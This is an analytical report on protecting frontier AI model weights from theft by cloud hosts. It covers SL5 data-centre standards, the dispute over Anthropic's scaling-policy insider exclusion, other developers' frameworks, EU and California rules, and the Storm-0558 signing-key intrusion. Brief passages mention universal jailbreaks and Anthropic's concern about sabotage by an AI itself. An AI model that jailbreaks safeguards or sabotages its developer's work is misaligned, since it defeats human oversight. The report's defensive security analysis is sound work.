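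The control plane, the administrative systems used to manage machines, would be one of the harder things to change. A hyperscaler normally shares these systems across many sites, which is much of what makes its cloud cheap and reliable. At an SL5 site, it would need a separate copy inside the air gap. The effort seems worthwhile, because *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) warns that a compromise of the management systems can spread across a whole cluster.

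The copy would also need updates. The draft requires outside code and configuration files to be held in a separate staging area for screening, because they could carry attacks on AI systems. Urgent security fixes would therefore reach the site later than the provider's other data centres. The provider's central security team also couldn't monitor the site remotely unless it too worked from a Red Zone. A developer that hired a hyperscaler for its large security operation would get less of that operation than it might expect.

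Suppose a server fails at night. If the developer employs the SenL-5 staff, two of them could let in the hyperscaler's technician and watch the repair. The hyperscaler would then do little more than provide the building and repairs, but the developer would have to staff the site around the clock. If the hyperscaler employs the SenL-5 staff, the developer saves that expense, but the hyperscaler's managers choose both the technician and the people watching the repair.

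A contract could reduce this problem by requiring one of the two people to come from the developer. The draft already requires at least one SenL-5 custodian to take part in approving operations on the weights, but it doesn't specify who employs the custodian.

Training across several sites would be harder still. Developers want to join distant data centres into one system when no single site has enough power or chips. Under the draft, enclaves at different sites may not connect directly over a network, so large transfers between them would have to go by disk. Thiergart and colleagues give the speculative example of some kinds of training exchanging updates this way once a day. They accept that the rule may make distributed training infeasible, which would remove one of the main reasons to rent from a company with many large sites.

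### Private vetting and government help

SenL-5 is a private substitute for a government security clearance. Applicants fill in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the US government's clearance form, and the company checks it against sources private employers may lawfully use. At the top two levels, the company also interviews applicants and people who know them. It repeats the screening at least every 18 months for the lowest level and every 13 months for the highest.

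Thiergart and colleagues call this the closest a private employer can feasibly get to a security clearance, but doubt that it is good enough. A state with years to prepare can give an agent a clean history and friendly references, and a private employer presumably can't search intelligence files for signs of this. They suggest the government might help through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. They are also unsure how to screen foreign staff to an equivalent standard, and how much monitoring California and Illinois law would allow.

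A hyperscaler that runs classified cloud regions already employs people with government clearances, which could give it an advantage over most developers. But the draft replaces those clearances with SenL-5 and has no rule on whether an existing clearance would count. According to the draft, government contractors can also get stronger network encryption devices than the ones it specifies, which might be another reason to use an established government supplier.

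Using the government's own system for everyone would cause other problems. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart argued that American clearances take too long for the AI industry, that many of its technical staff are not citizens, and that the usual separation of information would reduce productivity too much. She also thought persuading engineers to move to remote data centres would be extremely hard. The draft would instead let them work in Red Zones near home. This compromise could fail, because the draft leaves open whether anyone can secure the long-distance links against a leading state, even with several encryption devices in a row.

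The draft does not estimate the standard's cost, and much of the published doubt about its feasibility comes from people who want SL5 to succeed. For example, the Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the SL5 taskforce, says on its page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that it expects developers on the default path to automate AI research before they reach SL5.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic about a narrower goal. It proposes SL5 sites that only run finished models, and argues that they could be built today with proven technology. The sites would have fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access, which RAND concedes would make them unsuitable for general use. They would poorly suit the draft's main customer, an AI developer whose models write and test new code all day.

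The American government hasn't settled who may operate such sites either. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft that was open for comment until 25 September, analyses the computing environment and leaves the building, supply chain and personnel to a separate initiative. *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, Mondaq's legal commentary on the draft, summarises it as making operators, tenants and model owners share responsibility for a data centre with many customers, with most of the emphasis on operators. That would give a cloud provider more security duties, but it wouldn't give a developer guidance on protecting its weights from the provider.

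## Does Anthropic's policy cover theft by its cloud providers?

Anthropic says its security commitments did not cover a theft ordered by a cloud provider's executives. Its 2025 policy didn't state that exclusion, and several clauses suggest that such a theft was covered. Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026 and dropped the disputed wording, but didn't add a rule for cloud providers.

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, first published in September 2023. Until 2026 it used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that grew stricter as models became more capable. ASL-2, the default, required security that could stop most opportunistic attackers. A model needed ASL-3 safeguards once it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If Anthropic couldn't meet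 the required level, it promised to find equally good interim measures or, failing that, to delete the model's weights.

### The attackers on the 2025 list

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) promises strong protection under ASL-3 against hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime, terrorists, "corporate espionage teams" and internal employees. It also covers state-sponsored hackers who attack many targets at once without singling out Anthropic.

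Anthropic's policy does not cover state programmes that specifically target the company. It also excludes about ten non-state actors that have state-level resources or backing and can build new attacks from flaws nobody else knows about. Anthropic left both groups out because it expected tests to confirm that the model wouldn't make them much more dangerous.

A footnote then narrows the promise about employees to "basic" insiders, who have no access, permanent or temporary, to systems that process the weights. ASL-3 does not cover "sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it. The labels are slightly misleading because they describe access rather than skill. Even a junior engineer counts as sophisticated if they can request temporary access to those systems.

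Neither definition specifies whether an insider must work for Anthropic. An AWS technician who services the machines that run Claude has access to systems that process the weights. He is out of scope if "insider" includes cloud providers' employees, but not if it covers only Anthropic's own people.

### Eight words in a footnote

Version 2.2 introduced the exclusion of sophisticated insiders, which Anthropic's website describes as a minor revision. It took effect on 14 May 2025, days before Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the release of Claude Opus 4. The previous version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The change therefore removed from the policy's scope an Anthropic engineer with routine access who decided on his own to sell the weights.

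Anthropic gives its reasons in the policy's changelog. The weapons scenarios behind ASL-3 involve many people using a model without safeguards, which Anthropic thought more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a prompting method that reliably defeats the safeguards) than from theft. It added that few employees could steal a model, so they didn't increase the risk much. The other trigger for ASL-3 security was a model that could replace an entry-level researcher. In that case, Anthropic worried mainly about sabotage by the AI itself, which doesn't require theft.

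This is a reasonable argument about likelihood, but it gives less weight to how much damage one theft could do. A thief who posts the weights online gives everyone a model without safeguards at once, and Anthropic cannot patch that the way it can patch a jailbreak.

Critics also questioned whether Anthropic could exclude insiders and still keep its other promises. Criminal hackers often get in by taking over an employee's account. A commenter on a later post by Oliver Habryka pointed out that if the exclusion covers much of the technical staff, it is hard to see how Anthropic could be "highly protected" against organised cybercrime without also defending against attacks through those employees' accounts.

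Anthropic did add defences that would hinder a dishonest engineer, whether or not the policy required them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports more than 100 new security controls. An employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which it calls preliminary and somewhat experimental. Both controls cover the routes that Anthropic's staff and outside hackers would use. A team at the cloud provider that copied a server's memory from below Anthropic's software would not need Anthropic's approval or its network.

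The report lists attacks on cloud infrastructure providers among the supply chain threats Anthropic considered. The provider is the victim in these attacks, as it is in RAND's examples.

### Habryka's argument

In November 2025 Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, published *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. He had sent Anthropic a similar text a month or two earlier, and edited it for publication when Anthropic announced that Microsoft would join Amazon and Google in hosting Claude.

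Anthropic promised to withstand corporate espionage teams and made no exception for teams at the companies that host its weights, so Habryka takes the promise to include them. Everyone he had asked understood "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic.

He then argues that the weights are stored in many ordinary data centres, citing the long list of AWS and Google Cloud regions that offer Claude and the Microsoft announcement. A region could forward requests to another site, so the list doesn't prove that every region holds a copy. But his argument requires only one vulnerable site, and AWS itself runs the software that serves Claude on Bedrock.

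An executive at a cloud provider could order a team to take the weights. The team could alter the access logs, or have a new copy of Claude start on a machine it had prepared. Habryka doubts that Anthropic can view the providers' camera footage or has tamper-proof records of who enters the server rooms. Even if it did, he says, it would struggle to check that the servers were where the provider claimed, or that the cameras covered them.

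The fourth step is that a competent team with unlimited physical access could extract the weights from a running machine. Habryka cites a paper on confidential inference that Anthropic co-wrote and observes that most of the protections it proposes aren't standard in data centres. If all four steps hold, Anthropic was not protected against a group it had promised to withstand.

A commenter objected to the last step, arguing that physical access to a server does not necessarily give access to its data. The commenter pointed to AWS's Nitro System, which AWS designed to keep its own staff out of customers' data, and to a review by the security firm NCC Group that found no gaps undermining AWS's claims. Habryka answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have a very long record of breaking its security, and guessed that a "mildly sophisticated" team could get the weights from a typical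 rack.

Nitro doesn't refute Habryka's scenario, because in that scenario Amazon, which controls Nitro's design, wants the theft to succeed. Still, Habryka had not examined Anthropic's deployments, and his claim that extracting the weights would be fairly easy is an informed guess about hardware in general.

Habryka objected that Anthropic had published a specific security promise and, as he saw it, not kept it. He did not call the hosting arrangements reckless. He had long thought Anthropic's security promises unrealistically ambitious, and he was unsure whether good security at Anthropic was good for the world.

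### Two replies from Anthropic

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that Anthropic applies ASL-3 protections everywhere it deploys its models, including in the cloud, and had made no exceptions for the hosts Habryka named. He said he could not discuss specific partnerships.

This doesn't fully answer the objection, because ASL-3 could apply in full inside an AWS data centre and still exclude AWS's executives from the attackers it is meant to stop. Habryka therefore asked whether Anthropic was confident that none of its providers could extract the weights, even if senior executives were behind the attempt. According to Habryka, Clinton replied briefly that the May 2025 change addressed the concern, and added some comments off the record. That reply concerns what the policy covers, and Anthropic did not publicly claim that such a theft would fail.

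Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and defended its policy in the discussion, said more directly that the scenario was out of scope, that the May change made this clear, and that this was separate from Clinton's point about cloud environments. He thought "insider" naturally covered people at a partner company, and cited a definition from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. He said people with authorised access pose similar problems whoever employs them, and he thought guarding against them had limited benefit because the company already has reasons to keep the group small and well vetted.

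Karnofsky's main concern at this level of capability was terrorists acting alone or in small groups. Security that stops most opportunistic attackers would deal with much of that threat, and he did not think a hyperscaler's executives added much to it. This reasoning fits the purpose of ASL-3 well, since Google does not need Claude's weights to become dangerous and is unlikely to want a biological weapon. But the same is true of most companies that practise corporate espionage, and Anthropic had included those in its list of attackers to guard against.

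### Would a hyperscaler try it?

Karnofsky also doubted that the hyperscalers have teams whose job is to steal from partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft before AI became far more capable. Habryka agreed that a theft was unlikely. He guessed there was a 50 percent chance that at least one of Google, Amazon and Microsoft had a team able to carry one out, and about a 6 percent chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within the next year. He didn't derive either number from data.

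On Twitter, the neurotechnology entrepreneur Max Hodak put the chance of such a theft at roughly zero. He argued that it would almost certainly be a felony, that executives would go to prison, and that the damage to Microsoft would far exceed any gain.

Habryka responded with a hypothetical in which 30 percent of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, stealing the weights made that outcome 10 percent more likely, and the chance of getting caught was below 10 percent. If the 10 percent increase means percentage points, the theft would add about 3 percent to the company's expected value, so it would pay off unless exposure cost Microsoft at least 30 percent of its value. The calculation leaves out prison, which an executive might fear more than a fall in the share price. Habryka cited Volkswagen's emissions fraud as a case where people at a large company took a comparable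 risk for a smaller gain.

Hodak's argument is the stronger one on ordinary commercial incentives, since a hyperscaler's cloud business depends on customers trusting it not to steal from them. But Anthropic's promise doesn't depend on how likely the theft is, because the policy lists attackers by type and sets no minimum level of motivation. Even if motivation did matter, a rival AI developer would have more use for the weights than almost any other company.

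### How many people are insiders?

Habryka estimated that 2,000 to 3,000 people would count as "sophisticated insiders" under Karnofsky's reading. He and others he asked had expected 50 to 100. These figures are also guesses, and Karnofsky disputed the larger one. He thought partner companies had fewer insiders than Anthropic, and did not believe that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights.

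Karnofsky counted people with permission to access the weights, while Habryka counted people with access to machines that process them, which is how the footnote defines the category. Karnofsky then acknowledged that he had been thinking of authorised access, and that even after asking around he didn't know why the footnote was worded as it was.

This helped Habryka's case, because a data centre manager can usually reach the machines but has no permission to open the weights. If only authorised people count as sophisticated insiders, the exclusion no longer covers him. The policy would then apply to an espionage team made up of people like him, and Anthropic would have to show that the team would fail to steal the weights. Karnofsky guessed that people without authorisation would find it quite hard to get the weights out, but said he wasn't confident.

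Habryka concluded that the two still disagreed on whether Anthropic was meeting its commitments. By then he estimated that hundreds of people, or perhaps only tens, had both the opportunity and a motive to take the weights. He was about 75 percent confident that a neutral judge would prefer his reading.

### What the other clauses suggest

The rest of the 2025 policy mostly supports Habryka's reading of "insider". The footnote is attached to the words "internal employees". In the changelog, Anthropic justifies the exclusion by the small number of "employees" who could steal a model, an odd choice of word if it meant to include another company's staff. The ASL-2 rules, which ASL-3 builds on, also cover suppliers and workforce under separate headings, with regular security reviews under suppliers and the insider-risk programme under workforce.

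A clause on third-party environments requires Anthropic to document how its models will meet the ASL-3 criteria even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. This supports Clinton's claim that the standard still applies when the weights are in the cloud, but it leaves unclear whether the partner itself is one of the attackers the standard must protect against.

According to the activation report, Anthropic applied that clause by requiring partners to have equivalent controls, including role-based access, audit logs, penetration tests and "insider threat protections". Those insiders are presumably the partner's own, so Anthropic did sometimes use the word as Karnofsky does. But the partner operates these controls, so they offer little protection against its executives. In practice, Anthropic was treating the partner as a partly trusted provider.

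Karnofsky did not lead with Anthropic's other defence, which is that the policy excludes about ten non-state actors with state-level resources and the ability to develop new attacks. Habryka argues that this does not exclude the hyperscalers, because the theft would need neither a state's backing nor an unknown flaw. But the clause defines actors by their capabilities, not their methods, and it requires state-level resources, not a state's backing. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have the money and the security researchers to qualify. Habryka's stronger objection is that if these three qualify, so do many more companies, and the total would soon pass ten. The exclusion could plausibly cover a hyperscaler's management, though nothing in the policy shows that Anthropic had its own cloud providers in mind.

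The table applies both meanings of "insider" to the attackers who come through a provider, using the footnote's definition of access.

| Attacker | If provider staff are insiders | If only Anthropic staff are insiders |
|---|---|---|
| State intruder targeting Anthropic | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| Rogue technician with no access to the machines | In scope | Covered only if he works for a listed group, such as a crime syndicate |
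| Rogue technician with access to the machines | Out of scope | Covered only if he works for a listed group |
| Espionage team sent by executives | Out of scope | In scope, unless the provider is one of the ten or so excluded actors |
| Government that compels the provider | Not mentioned; probably out of scope as a targeted state programme | Not mentioned; probably out of scope as a targeted state programme |

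Habryka's reading makes the policy stricter towards executives. Oddly, though, a provider's technician who steals the weights for himself may not appear on either of Anthropic's lists, because he is neither an internal employee nor a corporate espionage team. Probably nobody drafting the policy thought carefully about people who work for the provider.

Under a footnote in the policy, where the text is unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic follows the judgement of its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy. An outside reviewer checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its security works. Anthropic's own interpretation therefore formally prevailed. But the same footnote commits Anthropic to try to clarify the ambiguity in the next update, and Karnofsky said he would push for a clarification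 or revision.

### The 2026 rewrite

The next update, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), was a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February. The latest of four later revisions, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. Its changelog lists no change to the treatment of insiders or cloud providers after version 3.0.

Version 3.4 still doesn't define "insider" and has no clause on the companies that host the weights. It no longer includes the lists of attackers in and out of scope, the promise about corporate espionage teams, or the clause on third-party environments. Anthropic now considers lists of required controls too rigid for future models. It prefers to specify what a developer should be able to argue about the risk.

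For models that could help amateurs make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic commits to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It also expects to keep meeting a broader goal, that neither individuals nor fairly small teams become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. Whether a theft breaches this goal depends more on who ends up with the weights than on who took them. A technician who sold a copy to a terrorist cell would breach it regardless of his employer, but an executive who copied Claude to study its design might not.

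The policy is stricter about insiders once AI could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. At that stage, Anthropic recommends that developers give even malicious insiders with the highest access little ability to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require restricting employees and contractors, "up to and including the company's CEO". Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy closely, welcomed this in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) as a requirement to protect against insiders. But Anthropic presents it as a recommendation for the whole industry that it can't promise to follow alone, and the passage refers to the developer's chief executive, not the cloud provider's.

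Another recommendation for that stage comes closer to Habryka's scenario. Anthropic suggests security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, strong enough to withstand the most capable plausible attackers who aren't bound by a credible, industry-wide safety regime. Developers inside such a regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights", which implies that developers outside one might be threats. Amazon, Google and Microsoft host Claude and also build their own AI models, so without such a regime they could be among the attackers Anthropic has to plan for, though Anthropic doesn't draw this conclusion itself.

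Readers who want to know how Anthropic treats its providers now have to look outside the policy. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months describing its security measures and how well they work. Its Responsible Scaling Officer must still review major contracts, including deployment partnerships. But Anthropic may redact the public reports to protect sensitive information or to meet its contractual obligations to other companies, and both reasons could easily apply to the terms on which a hyperscaler hosts Claude.

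## What do other developers' policies and the EU code say about cloud providers?

Other developers' published frameworks say even less than Anthropic's about theft through a cloud provider. The latest frameworks from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, and the one OpenAI wrote to meet new laws, don't mention a provider's management stealing weights or a government ordering a provider to hand them over. All five address insiders, but only Amazon's describes in any detail how the company restricts the people who run its data centres.

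METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers that have published one. Most of the policies, like Anthropic's, require stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. They often name states among those who might misuse a model, which is different from promising to stop states from stealing it.

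### OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI has two policies. The *Preparedness Framework*, now in its second version, covers the company's own approach to the most serious risks, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets Californian and European rules. When OpenAI (2026) published the governance framework in May, it said the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation and included practices that go beyond what the law requires.

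AI Lab Watch's blog post on the second version of the Preparedness Framework, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called for a discussion of which attackers OpenAI plans to withstand and which it doesn't, like the one in Anthropic's policy. The governance framework doesn't include one, since it names no outside attacker and no RAND level. OpenAI may still provide one elsewhere. eWeek reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework (*OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*).

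The governance framework does specify who counts as an insider. OpenAI screens and trains its "personnel (employees and contractors)" and monitors for unusual activity. "Contractors" more naturally means contract workers inside OpenAI than a hyperscaler's staff. A hyperscaler does have a contract with OpenAI, but OpenAI could hardly screen and train everyone who works in the hyperscaler's data centres.

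OpenAI's framework mentions a host only once, where it states that access controls and inspections protect the "hosting infrastructure". It doesn't specify whether OpenAI or the host carries out the inspections, and the host's own inspectors would offer little protection against the host's executives.

OpenAI also encrypts weights in storage and in transit, but its list of measures doesn't include protecting them while the model runs, when an ordinary host can read them from memory. OpenAI calls the list "non-exhaustive", so it may have such protection without listing it.

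xAI (2026) is more specific about attackers. Its framework, in force since 30 June, promises a documented "Security Goal" that identifies the attackers its defences are designed to stop. They include sophisticated non-state actors, insiders, state-sponsored actors and "other foreseeable actors". xAI plans to review the goal at least once a year.

This is the clearest promise about theft by states in any of the five frameworks, but it doesn't indicate how large a state operation xAI expects to stop. xAI bases its security on NIST 800-171, an American standard for protecting sensitive but unclassified information. On its own, that standard would be a weak defence against a leading intelligence service.

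xAI's security section doesn't define "insider" or mention a host. "Other foreseeable actors" could include a cloud provider's executives, but it could include almost anyone, so it commits xAI to very little.

### Google's use of RAND's levels

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, ties its security recommendations to RAND's levels more closely than the other four do. It recommends "Security Level 2+" for models that could contribute to severe harm through weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation. This level starts from RAND's SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. These measures include a dedicated insider-risk team, background checks, and tests that imitate advanced hacking groups, many of which work for states.

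Google recommends level 3 once AI has substantially sped up AI progress. It recommends level 4 for a model that can fully automate, at roughly the same cost, the work of any Google team that improves AI.

Google says it doesn't ask for stronger security at the lower stages because the people who would gain most from a model's help with weapons have low to medium resources. It thinks they are unlikely to be as skilled at stealing a model as RAND's OC3 groups. Karnofsky made a similar argument for Anthropic. This reasoning is weaker if a more capable thief steals the weights and then sells or publishes them.

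Google concedes that well-resourced states might want the weights of models that help with cyberattacks. It still considers higher security probably unwarranted, because it would slow innovation and because society could adapt and use AI to automate its defences. The company is deliberately accepting some risk from state intruders, and developers rarely publish such decisions. Google's reasoning depends heavily on timing, since a state could use a stolen model at once, while hospitals and power companies might take months to improve their defences.

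Google follows RAND's goals but not the detailed measures RAND lists under each level. RAND allows this, saying the measures should inform a security team's decisions, not override them. However, those measures contain almost everything RAND requires of a cloud provider, including the dedicated network at SL3 and the separate room and ban on third parties at SL4. This matters little for Google, which relies on its own infrastructure, but a developer that rents its machines and copied Google's approach would discard most of RAND's guidance on cloud providers.

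Google can also accept security below its recommended levels if that matches what other developers apply to similar models, or if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. It argues that the levels will be effective only if the whole industry adopts them.

### Developers that own the cloud

Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop models and also own the clouds that run them. For their own models, the developer and the cloud provider are departments of the same company, so the researchers who train a Google model and the technicians who repair its servers ultimately answer to the same chief executive.

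Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) treats operating its own infrastructure as an advantage, because Microsoft can apply safeguards to the hardware, the model and the surrounding software together. Microsoft promises to protect high-risk models against "most cybercrime groups and insider threats". It limits access to the weights of its most capable models to core research, safety and security teams, which appears to exclude most of the engineers who run Azure.

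For models that pose a critical risk, Microsoft expects to need tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave. Such limits resemble RAND's SL4, but Microsoft uses RAND's levels only as a benchmark and doesn't commit to meeting one. It also admits that security practices for critical-risk models need more work.

Amazon gives the fullest account of its own data centre staff. The people who build and run its data centres have no access to the software on the machines, and engineers have no special privileges on services they don't build or operate. Staff who don't normally work in a data centre must apply for temporary access to do a particular task. Amazon keeps entry records for at least ten years. It also ships finished server racks to central warehouses before sending them to individual regions, so a spy who tampers with a rack in the factory can't easily choose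 where it ends up.

Amazon says it has removed all human access to the machines behind its key management service, as it did with Nitro. Other services may still need emergency access, but operators must get permission in advance, and Amazon logs what they do.

Like Nitro, these rules restrain a rogue technician far more than they restrain Amazon's management. The framework directs reports of dangerous model capabilities to senior leadership but has no procedure for cases where senior leadership is the threat.

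When the developer owns the cloud, some of the provider-side threats change:

- **Rogue staff** are insiders on any reading, so the dispute between Habryka and Karnofsky over the word doesn't arise.
- **Management** can't steal the weights in the ordinary sense, because the company already owns them. Executives could still misuse the model.
- **Legal compulsion** reaches the company that owns the weights. A government can't order the host to keep the developer in the dark when they are the same company.
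- **State intruders** remain just as dangerous. One company can watch everything from the front door to the model, which a tenant cannot. But if both departments share an identity system, a single stolen login might open the cloud and the research accounts.

These advantages don't extend to a cloud customer. Google defines its frontier models by comparison with its other models, Amazon covers models "developed by Amazon", and Microsoft covers its own models and outside models that it substantially fine-tunes. Anthropic therefore can't rely on Google's framework to protect Claude on Google's machines. Anthropic benefits from Amazon's restrictions on technicians, which apply across AWS, but the commitments in Amazon's framework are about Amazon's models. Amazon already owns the weights of those models, whereas its executives have a commercial reason to want Claude's.

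### Comparing the policies

The table shows what each policy says about weight theft. "Named" means the policy identifies the attacker or includes a safeguard specifically against it. "Implied" means the policy's broader wording would reasonably include the attacker. "Excluded" means the developer has decided not to raise its security to stop that attacker. For Google, Microsoft and Amazon, "provider" means the company's own cloud business.

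| Policy and date | State intruders | Rogue provider staff | Provider management | Legal compulsion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, governance framework, May 2026 | Silent | Implied by security for "hosting infrastructure" | Silent | Silent |
| xAI, June 2026 | Named | Implied if they count as insiders | Silent | Silent |
| Google, April 2026 | Excluded at level 2+ for cyber; implied at level 4 | Implied as insiders | Silent | Silent |
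| Microsoft, February 2026 | Silent | Implied as insiders | Silent | Silent |
| Amazon, undated | Implied by "advanced threat actors" | Named | Silent | Silent |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Implied by a recommendation for later models | Implied if they count as insiders | Silent | Silent |

Meta is not in the table because its approach may vary from model to model. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced the company's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* in April. Under the framework, Meta promises a report with each frontier release, including an overview of how it protects the weights "against external or internal threats". Meta also publishes the weights of some models, after which there is nothing left for a host to steal.

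The last two columns contain no provisions, partly because these policies concern catastrophes and, as Karnofsky argued, a hyperscaler's executives add little to the threat of terrorism. As long as that is the main fear, it makes sense to leave commercial theft to contracts and criminal law.

This justification weakens as models get better at AI research. Google recommends level 4 because anyone with "adequate computational resources" who stole a model that automates research could quickly use it to build far more powerful ones. Hyperscalers have more computing power than almost anyone else, so by Google's reasoning a rival cloud company would be among the most dangerous thieves at that stage. Many developers would already be storing their weights with such a company.

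### The EU code and California's law

Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models, has developers set a security goal that identifies the attackers their defences should stop. xAI's "Security Goal" follows this approach. Judging by the frameworks that developers have written or revised since the code appeared, they need to plan at least for capable non-state groups and for insiders.

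The code's connection to RAND's security levels is easy to overstate. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws mainly on the code's safety and security chapter, and its imaginary developer meets at least the goal of RAND's SL3. But METR warns that the example may not fully comply with the code, so it doesn't show that the code requires SL3. OpenAI's governance framework is also the public summary of its framework under the code. OpenAI names no RAND level there, so it evidently believes it can comply without publishing one.

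In EU law, the provider of a model is the company that supplies the model, not the one that rents out the machines. OpenAI names its Irish subsidiary as the provider of its models in the EU and makes that subsidiary responsible for complying with the code. OpenAI also lists the physical security of hosting infrastructure among its own measures. A developer that moves its weights to a hyperscaler therefore appears to remain responsible for protecting them, and would have to answer for poor security at its host.

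That duty doesn't settle how far the developer should trust the host. One developer might choose a hyperscaler with excellent audits and rely on it completely, while another might use protected hardware to block the hyperscaler's access to the weights. Both could argue that they had protected the weights against non-state groups and insiders, even though only the second had planned for a dishonest host.

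California's law uses broader wording. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53*, a developer must describe how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers "by internal or external parties". That wording covers an AWS technician whether or not the developer defines cloud staff as insiders. But the requirement is to describe security practices, so a developer could comply with a few general sentences that don't mention the cloud provider.

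### What silence means

A developer that says nothing publicly about its cloud provider may still have a thorough plan for guarding against it. OpenAI's public document summarises a fuller framework, and xAI promises to maintain its Security Goal but doesn't promise to publish it. Google says its actual security may commonly exceed the levels it recommends. Each of them may or may not have private safeguards against a hostile provider, such as keys the provider can't use or a right to inspect its buildings.

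Developers have good reasons to keep such plans private, since a detailed description of the defences would help a thief, and publicly listing a business partner as a possible thief could upset the partner. But these reasons justify hiding the safeguards more than hiding which kinds of attacker the safeguards are for. Anthropic published a list of attacker types in 2025, and xAI's list doesn't reveal anything a foreign intelligence service could use.

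A vaguer policy is also harder to break. Habryka could accuse Anthropic of missing its commitments because Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams. He couldn't make the same case against OpenAI's governance framework, which doesn't mention such teams, even if OpenAI's hosts could take its weights just as easily. Developers who want to avoid such criticism have a reason to be vague. A developer could remove much of the ambiguity, with almost no loss of security, by stating whether "insider" includes its cloud provider's staff.

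## What did the Storm-0558 intrusion show about trusting a hyperscaler?

In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government read senior American officials' email on Microsoft's servers. The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, used a key stolen from Microsoft, so it didn't need anyone's password. The intrusion is strong evidence that a state can defeat a hyperscaler's login system. Taking model weights this way would be harder, but how much harder depends mostly on how the developer manages its keys.

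Most of what the public knows about the case comes from the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board was an American panel of government officials and private security experts that investigated major cyber incidents. It gathered evidence from 20 organisations, including Microsoft, its main competitors and several victims.

### How one key opened the mailboxes

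When someone logs in to a cloud service, an identity system issues a token, a short piece of data that identifies the user, and signs it with a secret key. Other services check the signature and let the user in without asking for the password again. Anyone who has the key can therefore forge a token for another user.

The stolen key dated from 2016 and belonged to Microsoft's system for consumer accounts. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021. But Microsoft replaced its consumer keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them in 2021 after the manual process contributed to a major cloud outage. It also had no alarm to warn staff that an active key was getting old, so the 2016 key still worked in 2023.

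The key should have given access only to consumer mailboxes. At customers' request, Microsoft had created a single list of valid signing keys for consumer and business accounts, but it hadn't properly updated its software to tell the two apart. Exchange Online, its email service for businesses and governments, therefore accepted tokens signed with the consumer key. According to the Board, the key and this flaw together gave Storm-0558 access to "essentially any Exchange Online account anywhere in the world".

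The group used this access sparingly, which Microsoft believes was partly to avoid detection. It entered accounts at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the American ambassador to China, and a congressman on the Armed Services Committee. The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

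### A customer noticed first

The State Department discovered the intrusion in mid-June. It paid for a premium licence that included a log of access to mailbox items, and its security team had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag unusual access. Although the rule had raised false alarms before and the new activity could have been normal, the team investigated and called Microsoft the next day.

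Microsoft at first assumed that the hackers had stolen ordinary login details or broken into someone's device. Ten days later, it realised they were using tokens that its identity system had never issued. After Microsoft revoked the key and blocked the forged tokens, Storm-0558 almost immediately tried to get back in by phishing.

Few if any other victims had the log that State used to detect the intrusion. The Commerce Department heard from Microsoft a week after State's call, but couldn't examine the earlier activity in its own mailboxes because Microsoft hadn't collected detailed logs for customers without the premium licence. The Board criticised Microsoft for failing to detect the theft of its "cryptographic crown jewels" on its own. State was an unusually capable customer because its security team had three years' experience of building such alerts, and a small AI developer might not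 have noticed the intrusion.

### The theft Microsoft couldn't explain

Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how Storm-0558 got the key, including that an insider stole it and that the group used a quantum computer to break Microsoft's encryption. Nine months after the discovery of the intrusion, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the theft had happened, and it lacked the logs to find out.

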